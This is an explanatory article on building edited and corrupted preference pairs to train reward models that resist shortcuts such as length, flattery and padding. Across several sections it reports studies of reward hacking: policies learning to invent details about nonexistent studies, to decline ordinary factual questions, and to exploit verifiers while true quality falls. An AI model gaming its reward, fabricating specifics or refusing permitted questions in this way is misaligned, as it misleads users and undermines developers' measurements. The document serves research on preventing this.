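# Synthetic preference pairs made by corrupting or editing model responses

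## Reward models, preference pairs and the policy outputs they misjudge

Edited preference pairs are synthetic training data for reward models, the models that score a language model's responses. To make a pair, a developer changes an existing response in a known way and labels the better version based on that change. If the developer inserts a wrong date, for example, the edited response is known to be worse without anyone comparing the two. The method addresses a common fault of reward models, their reliance on *shortcuts*, which are features such as length or flattery that accompany good responses in the training data without making them good. When developers train a language model to score higher on a reward model with this fault, its responses show more of these features as well as better quality.

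The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the steps. Developers fine-tune a language model on example responses, then sample pairs of responses from it. People mark the response they prefer in each pair, and developers train a reward model on those judgments. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the *policy*, so that its responses score higher. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which is better or that they are equal.

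### From pairs to a score

A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that returns one number, r, for a prompt and a response. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects this number to the labels:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one scores two points higher, its probability is 0.881. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

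Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

−log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.127 when the better response leads by two points, 0.693 when the scores are level and 2.127 when the better response trails by two. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores in every pair apart, but more weakly as the gap grows. The formula has no term for why a response won. Any feature that predicts the label, including length, can therefore lower the loss and end up affecting the score.

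Some reward models read both responses at once. The one used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) takes the prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B". The probability of "A" is used as the probability that response A is better. A reward model used only to judge whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct is called a *verifier*.

### Three uses of the score

In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the policy, so the optimization pressure on the reward model comes only from N. A larger N gives more chances for a response to score well for a bad reason.

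Reinforcement learning changes the policy. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective usually includes a penalty:

average of r − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

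A reward model can also label pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without any reinforcement learning, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the penalised objective above. The policy that maximises it has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. With π for the policy's probability of a response and π₀ for the starting model's, the loss becomes

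−log sigmoid(β log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)])

DPO needs labelled pairs but no separate reward model, unless the pairs have no labels yet. Liu and colleagues had a policy write five responses per prompt, used their reward model to compare all ten possible pairs, and trained the policy on the best and worst responses. With DPO too, a shortcut in the reward model reaches the policy through the labels.

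### Drift and overoptimization

A reward model is trained on responses from the starting model, but it then has to score responses from a policy that moves further from that model with every update. Ackermann and colleagues show why adding more of the same pairs does not fix this, even with unlimited data. A reward model generally cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, so training finds the best fit to the responses in the data, which is generally not the best fit to what the policy writes later. The policy also encounters the reward model's errors more often than it would by chance, because training reinforces responses that score too high. The result is *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

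The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. As they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose, peaked and then declined. For best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above), so it peaked at d = α/(2β). If the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would climb more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. The decline must therefore have another cause, and systematic errors such as shortcuts are an obvious candidate.

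The most detailed recent picture comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small policies (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) against two proxy reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, which were equally accurate on held-out pairs, at 79.8%. Quality levelled off instead of collapsing, an outcome they attribute to the KL penalty, but 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no counterpart in the gold score. The exploits differed sharply between the two proxies:

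- The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident specifics. Policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions.
- The Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

The policies already made things up in 83% and 95% of cases before any reinforcement learning, so the invention figures need to be compared with those rates. Refusals to answer changed more, from starting rates of 10% and 21%. Two reward models with the same accuracy produced nearly opposite faults, so a developer cannot predict from accuracy on ordinary pairs which shortcut a policy will learn.

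The gold score can still fall outright, and not only with learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from checklists of criteria, the gold score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain that grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fit the square root of log M well. If the gain followed that law exactly, the 500-fold increase across this range would raise it by only about 40%. Optimising beyond what the data support risks overoptimisation. The derivation assumes, however, that pairs are chosen without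 knowledge of the responses' quality. Edited pairs violate this assumption by design, so the limit does not directly apply to them.

Other remedies keep the same set of pairs. Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrain the reward model with more weight on the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a term to the loss that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. Reweighting can only use text that has already been sampled, which may include few responses full of flattery, whereas a developer can create such responses by editing.

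### One response, four edits

Each row of the table pairs the same response with an edited version of it. The prompt is "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and the original response is "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 days. Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched."

| Edit | What changes | Label of the edited version |
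|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "about 27 days" becomes "about 14 days" | worse |
| Padding | a new opening: "There is a lot to say about this topic, and it helps to go through it step by step." | worse |
| Flattery | a new opening: "What a superb question! You clearly have an astronomer's mind." | worse |
| Paraphrase | the whole text becomes "One spin of the Moon lasts about 27 days, as long as one orbit. Earth's gravity braked the spin until they agreed." | equal |

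All four are *edited pairs*, in which at least one response is a deliberate alteration of another and the alteration determines the label. Pairing a response with a prompt it wasn't written for also counts. An edit meant to make a response worse is a *corruption*. The wrong fact gives a *hard negative*, a worse response that closely resembles the better one; here they differ by a single number. Padding and flattery are also *counterfactual edits*, which are meant to change one feature and keep everything else the same. Neither changes any statement about the Moon, so a reward model that scores the padded or flattering version higher is relying on something other than the answer. The paraphrase makes a *tie pair*, in which the two responses are equally good.

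Edits can also improve a response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to degrade good responses and improve weak ones, and labelled the improved version "better". A language model that makes such edits is the *editor model*, and each designed kind of edit, such as padding or arithmetic errors, is an *edit family*.

The labels depend on the developer's judgement of what makes a response good. A developer who finds a friendly opening harmless could label the flattery pair a tie, and the reward model would then learn to ignore flattery instead of scoring it lower. Developers are less likely to disagree about the pair with the wrong fact.

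"Better" and "worse" fit the Bradley-Terry loss as it stands. A tie needs a different one. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a simple device from the statistics of comparisons: count a tie as half a win and half a loss. Applied to reward models, as by Srivastava and colleagues, this gives the tie loss

−½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. At d = 0 both terms equal log 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. At d = 2 it is the average of the two values from before, 0.127 for a two-point lead and 2.127 for a two-point deficit, which makes 1.127. At d = −2 it is again 1.127. The minimum lies at zero difference, and training on a tie pair therefore pulls the scores together from either side. The slope of the loss is sigmoid(d) − ½, so the pull is 0.381 at a gap of two points and vanishes as the gap closes.

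In the Moon example, the tie loss would apply only to the paraphrase. The other three pairs would train the reward model to score the original above its edited copy. Because the two texts are nearly identical, this training mainly changes how the model scores the feature that differs.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers who experiment with edited pairs mostly report results on a few standard tests. *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, using chat, safety and reasoning prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mainly measures how often a reward model picks the one correct response out of four. AlpacaEval tests the policy instead. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge model would prefer the policy's responses to a baseline's if both were equally long.

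Correcting for length made one GPT-4 model's win rate much less sensitive to whether it was told to be concise or detailed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that changing the prompt from concise to detailed raised the model's uncorrected win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then fitted a regression that separates the contributions of the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction, and set the length term to zero. With this correction, the same prompt change raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

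Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. One of its six domains, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a model's scores for correct answers differ less from each other than from its scores for incorrect ones.

Scores on such tests predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N selection better than they predict the quality of the policy it trains. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the results of best-of-N selection. In PPO training with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly when their own training had started from a different fine-tuned model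 than the policy's. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between the score and the quality of the policy after RLHF. A gain of a few points on RewardBench is therefore good evidence that a reward model ranks such pairs better, but weak evidence about the policy it would train.

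## Why editing one feature of a response can separate it from quality

If the better response in every training pair were also the longer one, a reward model that scored quality and one that counted words would produce the same label for every pair. Testing them on more pairs from the same source would not reveal the difference. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind does not help.

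### An example with two weights

Let a reward model compute its score from just two features:

r = a × quality + b × length

Suppose the better response in each ordinary pair leads by one unit of quality and one unit of length. The gap between their scores is then a + b. If judges pick the better response 88.1% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a gap of 2, and many pairs of weights add up to 2. The table shows how three kinds of change to a response affect its score under four of these pairs of weights.

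| Weights (a, b) | Ordinary pair: quality +1, length +1 | Padding: quality 0, length +1 | Useful detail: quality +1, length +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary pairs can't be used to tell the rows apart, but the difference matters because a policy trained against (0, 2) can raise its score by padding alone.

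We can add one tie pair, in which the second response is a padded copy of the first. Both have the same quality, so the gap is b, and the tie loss is lowest at b = 0. The ordinary pairs still require a + b = 2, so the only solution is a = 2 and b = 0. A single tie pair is enough here because it doesn't conflict with the ordinary pairs.

Labelling the padded copy "worse" instead makes the loss on that pair −log sigmoid(−b), which keeps falling as b becomes more negative. The loss on the ordinary pairs stays low as long as a rises to compensate, so the weights can drift from (2, 0) to (3, −1) and beyond. At (3, −1), a response that adds useful detail scores one point lower than the shorter, weaker response it improves on.

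"Equal" can also be the wrong label. Suppose the padding buries the answer and lowers quality by half a unit. A tie label then requires b = 0.5a, which together with a + b = 2 gives weights of about (1.33, 0.67). The reward model then rewards length to offset the lost quality. "Equal" is right when the edit makes no difference to the reader, and "worse" is right when it harms the response. With a "worse" label, weights of (2, 0) already score the padded copy a point lower, but the loss falls further if the weight on length becomes negative. A developer who labels padding "worse" therefore also needs pairs in which a much longer response is preferred for its useful detail, since these raise the loss at weights such as (3, −1).

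### From perfect to partial correlation

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. They call S the quality signal, meaning how much better one response serves the prompt than the other, and A the artifact, meaning anything that depends on the responses alone, such as length or bold type. Their Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary training cannot always distinguish a world in which A influences the preference from one in which it doesn't. The proof takes the extreme case of perfect correlation, A = kS + m. Leaving out the noise terms, suppose only quality matters, so that the probability of preferring the first response is sigmoid(βS + α). Substitution gives

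βS + α = (β − k)S + A + (α − m)

The two sides are equal for every pair, even though the artifact has a weight of 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

Features are less tightly correlated in real data. In about 60% of the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the preferred response was the longer one, and the other 40% provide some information about which feature matters. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured what happens as pairs that help distinguish the features become rarer. They used responses already rated for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two ratings, and trained reward models on only the texts and the labels.

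| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where the two ratings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs barely changes, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal most of the damage. The source dataset, UltraFeedback, has a natural correlation of 0.63, so the third row is close to normal practice.

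The relative weight of the two ratings affects the label only when one response scores higher on truthfulness and the other on instruction following. If the differences between the responses' ratings are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at zero correlation, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the term *causal misidentification* for a reward model's reliance on features that merely accompany the true causes of a preference. Both ratings in this experiment were real components of quality, so a reward model can confuse one component with another as well as with something superficial like length.

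Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard the loss of accuracy in this experiment as statistical, which means that unlimited ordinary pairs could remove it as long as every combination of features sometimes occurs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Selective Tie Learning*, which analyzes DPO with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features. In their analysis, reliance on a shortcut persists even with unlimited pairs, either because the shortcut predicts the winner directly or because it correlates with real quality and so predicts the winner indirectly. The experiments in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) fit the second view better, because standard methods improved only marginally as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000. On either view, a pair that separates two features is more useful than another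 pair in which they change together.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An *intervention* sets a feature deliberately, whereas an observation records the value the feature already has. A *counterfactual* is the same case with only that feature changed. In medicine nobody sees the counterfactual, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. With text, an editor can write it, at least approximately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preferences on pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ in a single factor.

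The difference between observing and intervening shows up clearly when researchers measure a finished reward model. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the causal effect of a feature as the average of

score of the response with the feature − score of the same response without it

A simpler method compares the average score of long responses with that of short ones, but this mixes the effect of length with the effects of all the other differences between them. Across several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than a method based on rewriting. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it.

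*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns the same idea into a requirement. A model is *counterfactually invariant* to length if it gives the same output for a text and for every counterfactual version of it with a different length. Each tie pair trains this property directly on one response.

Without counterfactual texts, developers can only enforce a weaker condition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, consider it very hard to turn a response of length 100 into a true counterfactual of length 50, so they sort responses into bins by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between bins. This method fails in the two-weight example, where longer responses really are better. Equal average scores for long and short responses then require a + b = 0, which leaves the reward model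 unable to distinguish good responses from bad ones. The causal graph they assume excludes this case, because in it the part of a response that length does not influence is statistically independent of length. A tie pair needs no such assumption about the population, since both of its texts have the same content.

### Where the unwanted arrow ends

Researchers draw these ideas as causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The simplest recent one comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*:

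- Wanted path: prompt and response → causal factors → score
- Unwanted path: prompt and response → non-causal factors, such as length → score

The aim is to block the second path. Yang and colleagues block it inside the network by splitting its internal representation in two and computing the score from only one part. Edited pairs are meant to block it through the training data.

The unwanted arrow is in a different place in other graphs. In Liu and colleagues' graph, it runs from the artifact to the preference label, and their training data are meant to remove it by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also draw an arrow from the spurious factor to the human label, to represent biased judges. In Srivastava and colleagues' graph, the true reward depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes of the response, and the unwanted arrow points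 to the learned reward model.

If the judges are sound and longer responses merely tend to be better, tie pairs separate the effect of length from that of quality, which the ordinary labels do not. If the judges themselves favour length, tie pairs contradict the ordinary labels, and the best-fitting b depends on how many there are of each. Suppose judges prefer the longer of two equally good responses 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to b = 1. Adding an equal number of tie pairs moves the best-fitting b to 0.47, and adding nine times as many moves it to 0.09. A single tie pair, which was enough in the first example, would barely change b here.

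### Does the edit change only its target?

Language models asked to change one thing often change others. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by editing whether film reviews started with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made the opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

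Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the first rewrite with the second gives the correct effect of zero. The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the target feature. Reber and colleagues use it for measurement, but the same reasoning applies to training, because two rewritten texts are less likely to differ in the changes the editor habitually makes than an original and a rewrite.

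In the two-weight example, the original problem returns if the editor also polishes the grammar while lengthening a text. If c is the weight on polish, the tie pair requires b + c = 0 instead of b = 0, so b = 1 and c = −1 satisfies it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that editing a quality attribute may also change spurious ones, and they add tie pairs partly for that reason.

A subtler difficulty is that a counterfactual depends on circumstances that the text doesn't reveal. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) analyse an editor that guesses the most likely context of each text and edits accordingly. They show that training on such edits may not produce the intended invariance, and give a language task in which it doesn't. Language models used as editors plausibly guess the context in much the same way.

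### Is the label true?

A preference label can be right for some readers and wrong for others. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive, while lay users don't ask about such topics and don't like jargon. Expertise is a *confounder* here because it influences both the prompts and the preferences. If a developer removes the jargon from an answer and labels the result "better", the label is right for lay users but may be wrong for the experts who asked the question.

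Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of confounding on a dataset of prompts written to test either helpfulness or harmlessness, with every response pair labeled for both objectives. When each objective appeared in training only with its own type of prompt, three reward models of different designs reached 64–68% accuracy on matching combinations of prompt and objective, and 54–55% on mismatched ones, barely above chance. When they assigned objectives to prompts at random, accuracy on the mismatched combinations rose to 60–64%.

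Editing responses would not have fixed this, because an edit does not change the link between the prompt and the person judging it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose changing how the data is collected, for example by assigning prompts to judges at random or asking people why they chose as they did.

### Is the feature irrelevant to quality?

No dataset alone can show whether a dependence is "spurious". Veitch and colleagues describe this as a judgement that each analyst must make for a particular use. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic product reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful for that reason. Enthusiasm then affects helpfulness through detail that readers value, and a model trained to ignore every consequence of enthusiasm would also ignore that detail.

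A feature's relevance can also vary with the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the best length depends on the prompt. No single weight b describes that, and tie pairs that change response length for all kinds of prompts would train the reward model to ignore length even where it matters. A developer can avoid this by keeping the change in length small or by choosing labels separately for each kind of task.

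Liu and colleagues make a broad version of the assumption by treating everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. This has the considerable advantage of covering shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but it also includes correct spelling and clear sentences, which most readers would count as part of quality.

### Does the lesson extend to unedited responses?

A reward model could learn to ignore padding in edited copies and still favour length in a policy's unedited responses. The best check is to train on ordinary pairs plus ties, then test on unedited pairs in which the shortcut's correlation with the label is reversed. Moya and colleagues did this with a small Llama model trained by DPO. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels, and seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, accompany the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test.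 In the other, the model should prefer the safer of two responses, which usually contains more copies of an emoji in training but fewer in the test.

With 500 randomly chosen tie pairs, the model reached 74.6% on the hotels and 59.3% on the emoji task. With the 500 ties on which the originally trained model showed the largest score gap, it reached 92.1% and 68.4%. A tie pair without a score gap has no effect on training. Some ties can increase reliance on shortcuts overall, because when a tie lowers the weight on one shortcut, the ordinary pairs cause the other weights to readjust. In simulations, the formula that Moya and colleagues derived predicted the direction of a tie's effect in 99.8% of cases.

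So the lesson can carry over, but in both tasks the experimenters knew the shortcuts and could edit them exactly. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data.

Transfer is less dependable when edits cover only some aspects of quality. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using edits that people had made to reverse the correct answer. Classifiers trained on edits that only inserted words were 79.3% accurate on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for classifiers trained on the same amount of ordinary data. But they were less accurate than the ordinary-data classifiers on edits that replaced words (67.8% vs. 75.2%) and edits that changed a negation (55.0% vs. 69.3%). In the linear model that Joshi and He use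 to explain these losses, training recovers the ideal classifier if edits change every genuine feature. A genuine feature that the edits never change appears the same under both labels, so it looks as uninformative as a shortcut. In one version of the model, edited data do worse than unedited data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

Preference pairs behave a little differently. A feature that the edit leaves unchanged cancels out of the score gap, so training on the edited pair doesn't directly change that feature's weight, but it can do so indirectly. Suppose quality consists of accuracy and relevance, with weights a₁ and a₂, and ordinary pairs differ by one unit in both and are best fit when a₁ + a₂ = 2. Adding pairs in which the edit lowers only accuracy, by one unit, raises a₁. When the reward model gives the accurate version a 95% chance of winning,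 a₁ is 2.94, and the ordinary pairs are best fit with a₂ at −0.94, which penalizes relevance. Corrupting relevance in other pairs would counter this. Joshi and He found a similar benefit from using more types of edits, which made classifiers more accurate on sentences from a different dataset even with the size of the training set held fixed.

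## How an edited pair is made, labelled and checked

The label on an edited pair comes from the way the developer made the pair, so a fault in the process can produce a wrong label that nobody notices. Published methods differ in detail, but most follow some version of these steps:

1. Choose a source response, either from an existing preference dataset or from the current policy's output. The source has to suit the edit. Adding an error to an answer that is already wrong gives a pair with no correct response in it.
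2. Choose an edit family. The change may not affect quality in the way the developer assumes. In a worked example from Srivastava and colleagues, a language model lists what would make an answer about global warming more concise, and the list includes leaving out essential details. An editor that followed this advice would make the answer worse, yet the label would be "better".
3. Prompt the editor model to make the change and leave everything else alone. Some requests are too hard for the editor. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, struggled to get GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a specified bias and were also difficult enough. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better.
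4. Verify that the edit made the intended change and no other. For a single changed date, a program can compare the two texts word by word. For a complete rewrite, the checker is usually another language model, which may overlook the same things as the editor.
5. Assign the label "better", "worse" or "equal". Readers may disagree with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The majority preferred the more flattering version about half the time, so labelling every flattering version "worse" would contradict the majority in about half of those pairs.
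6. Filter the pairs, usually to keep those that the current reward model finds difficult. This can raise the proportion of wrong labels.
7. Mix the edited pairs with ordinary ones and train. With too few edited pairs the reward model barely changes, and with too many it may learn to recognise the editor's style instead of the flaw. Park and colleagues added 8,504 synthetic pairs to 268,000 ordinary ones, or about 3% of the total.

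Editing is fairly cheap. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that editing 600,000 responses cost about $120, compared with about $300 to train a reward model like their baseline.

Verification is easiest in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, but the program may be much more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) tested a checker called Math-Verify on responses whose correctness was known. Of the 360 responses it accepted, 96% were correct, but so were 28% of the 738 it rejected. It rejected these correct responses mostly because it could not extract answers written in unexpected formats.

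Hong and colleagues choose source responses that this checker accepts, ask a language model to make them wrong, and keep an edited copy only if the checker rejects it. The second check therefore relies on rejection, the weaker kind of verdict. Rejections are probably more reliable here than the 28% suggests, because the source's answer was in a format the checker could read. If the model leaves both the answer and its format unchanged, the checker should accept the copy, and the copy is discarded. But if the model changes only the format, the checker could reject a correct response, which would then be labelled "worse".

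### Dataset responses and policy samples

Many methods, including that of Srivastava and colleagues, edit the responses in a fixed preference dataset, which is convenient because the responses already exist and are ranked. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that the responses in open datasets typically come from outdated or mismatched models. Training on them can make a reward model less accurate on the text it later has to score.

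Editing old responses adds variety only in ways the developer has thought of, and a policy may develop others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy to write replies to counselling patients and another to write stories, each against a reward model alone. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A developer can easily write edits that add or remove these habits after seeing them, but would probably not have guessed them from a dataset.

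Developers can see which habits are spreading by looking at fresh policy samples. Using these samples also makes the unedited text in each pair resemble what the reward model will score next, which matters because overoptimization develops as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data.

Hong and colleagues build this into reinforcement learning for mathematics. At each training step, the policy writes 16 responses per problem and is updated using the verifier's scores. Math-Verify then picks a correct response, a language model turns it into a wrong one, and the pair is used to update the verifier. The verifier trains only on problems that yield a valid pair. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for each source of reward.

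| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed verifier | Math-Verify alone | Verifier updated with edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.9% | 38.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.2% | 42.7% |

With the fixed verifier, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one of the benchmarks collapsed around step 120 while its training reward jumped to nearly the maximum. The updated verifier prevented this, although its accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 89.7%, so ordinary test accuracy gave little sign of how exploitable the verifier was. But the advantage over using Math-Verify as the reward was only about half a percentage point, and the method needs a checker like Math-Verify to make its pairs. It would be harder to apply to counselling or stories, where no program can confirm that a response is good.

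In the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues made pairs by selecting policy samples rather than editing them. During training, a language model had identified 20 undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour. They paired responses that showed at least one of these behaviours with responses to the same prompt that showed none. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. On an outside benchmark, a policy trained against the retrained model again improved at first and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. Most of the behaviours it exploited were new.

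Three features of this design may have limited the benefit. Selected responses differ in many ways besides the flagged behaviour, so the pairs do not isolate it. The preferred responses also had to be in the top quarter of the original reward model's scores, which may have preserved that model's other shortcuts. Finally, the researchers collected the pairs only once, whereas Hong and colleagues made new ones at every step.

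Neither experiment isolates the effect of the text's source. A direct test would apply the same edits to dataset responses and policy samples, keeping the number of pairs and the frequency of updates equal. Hong and colleagues replaced a fixed verifier with a continually updated one, so their result supports repeated updates with edited pairs but does not show how much the policy samples contributed.

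### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), compares two edited texts so that the editor's habitual changes, such as corrected typos, affect both.

Let Re(y, 1) be the editor's rewrite of response y with the feature, and Re(y, 0) its rewrite without it. For a response that has the feature at the start, the estimated effect is

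r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

The editor removes the feature and then restores it, and the original text drops out of the comparison. For a response that starts without the feature, the order is reversed:

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging over all responses gives the feature's average effect. Averaging over only those that already have the feature measures how much they would lose without it, and averaging over only those that lack it can give quite a different result.

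To see why the unintended changes cancel, suppose the score is a sum, f + g, where f depends on the feature and on content that the editor never alters, and g depends on things the editor may alter by accident, such as spelling. Comparing an original that has the feature with a single rewrite gives, on average,

f(with) − f(without) + g(original) − g(rewritten)

If the editor corrects spelling, the last two terms differ and bias the result. After two rewrites, both g terms refer to rewritten text, so they cancel on average.

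This requires the unintended changes to have the same distribution in both directions. An editor that adds examples when it lengthens a text and removes caveats when it shortens one would violate this condition. The score must also be a sum of the two parts, so that a typo, for instance, lowers the score by the same amount in a long response as in a short one. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions. In their test with typos and opening vowels, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

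When both texts in a pair are rewrites, unintended differences can cancel on average across pairs. This is less than ideal for training, because the two texts in any one pair may still differ in spelling or tone. But if those differences favour the preferred text as often as the other one, they don't predict the label, so learning them does little to help the reward model predict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues make their comparison pairs this way. They have a language model amplify a feature, such as jargon, then rewrite the result to reduce the feature again, and they compare the two rewrites. However, neither text is then a response written by a policy, so the pair loses some of the advantage of starting from policy samples.

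### Filtering by difficulty

If the reward model already gives the labelled winner a 99% chance of being preferred, the slope of the loss is only 0.01 and training on the pair barely changes the model. Developers therefore often discard easy pairs. Srivastava and colleagues train a baseline reward model on the ordinary data and score every edited pair with it. They keep a "better" or "worse" pair if the baseline gives the labelled winner less than an 80% chance (a lead of less than 1.39 points), and a tie pair if it gives either response more than a 70% chance (a gap of more than 0.85 points).

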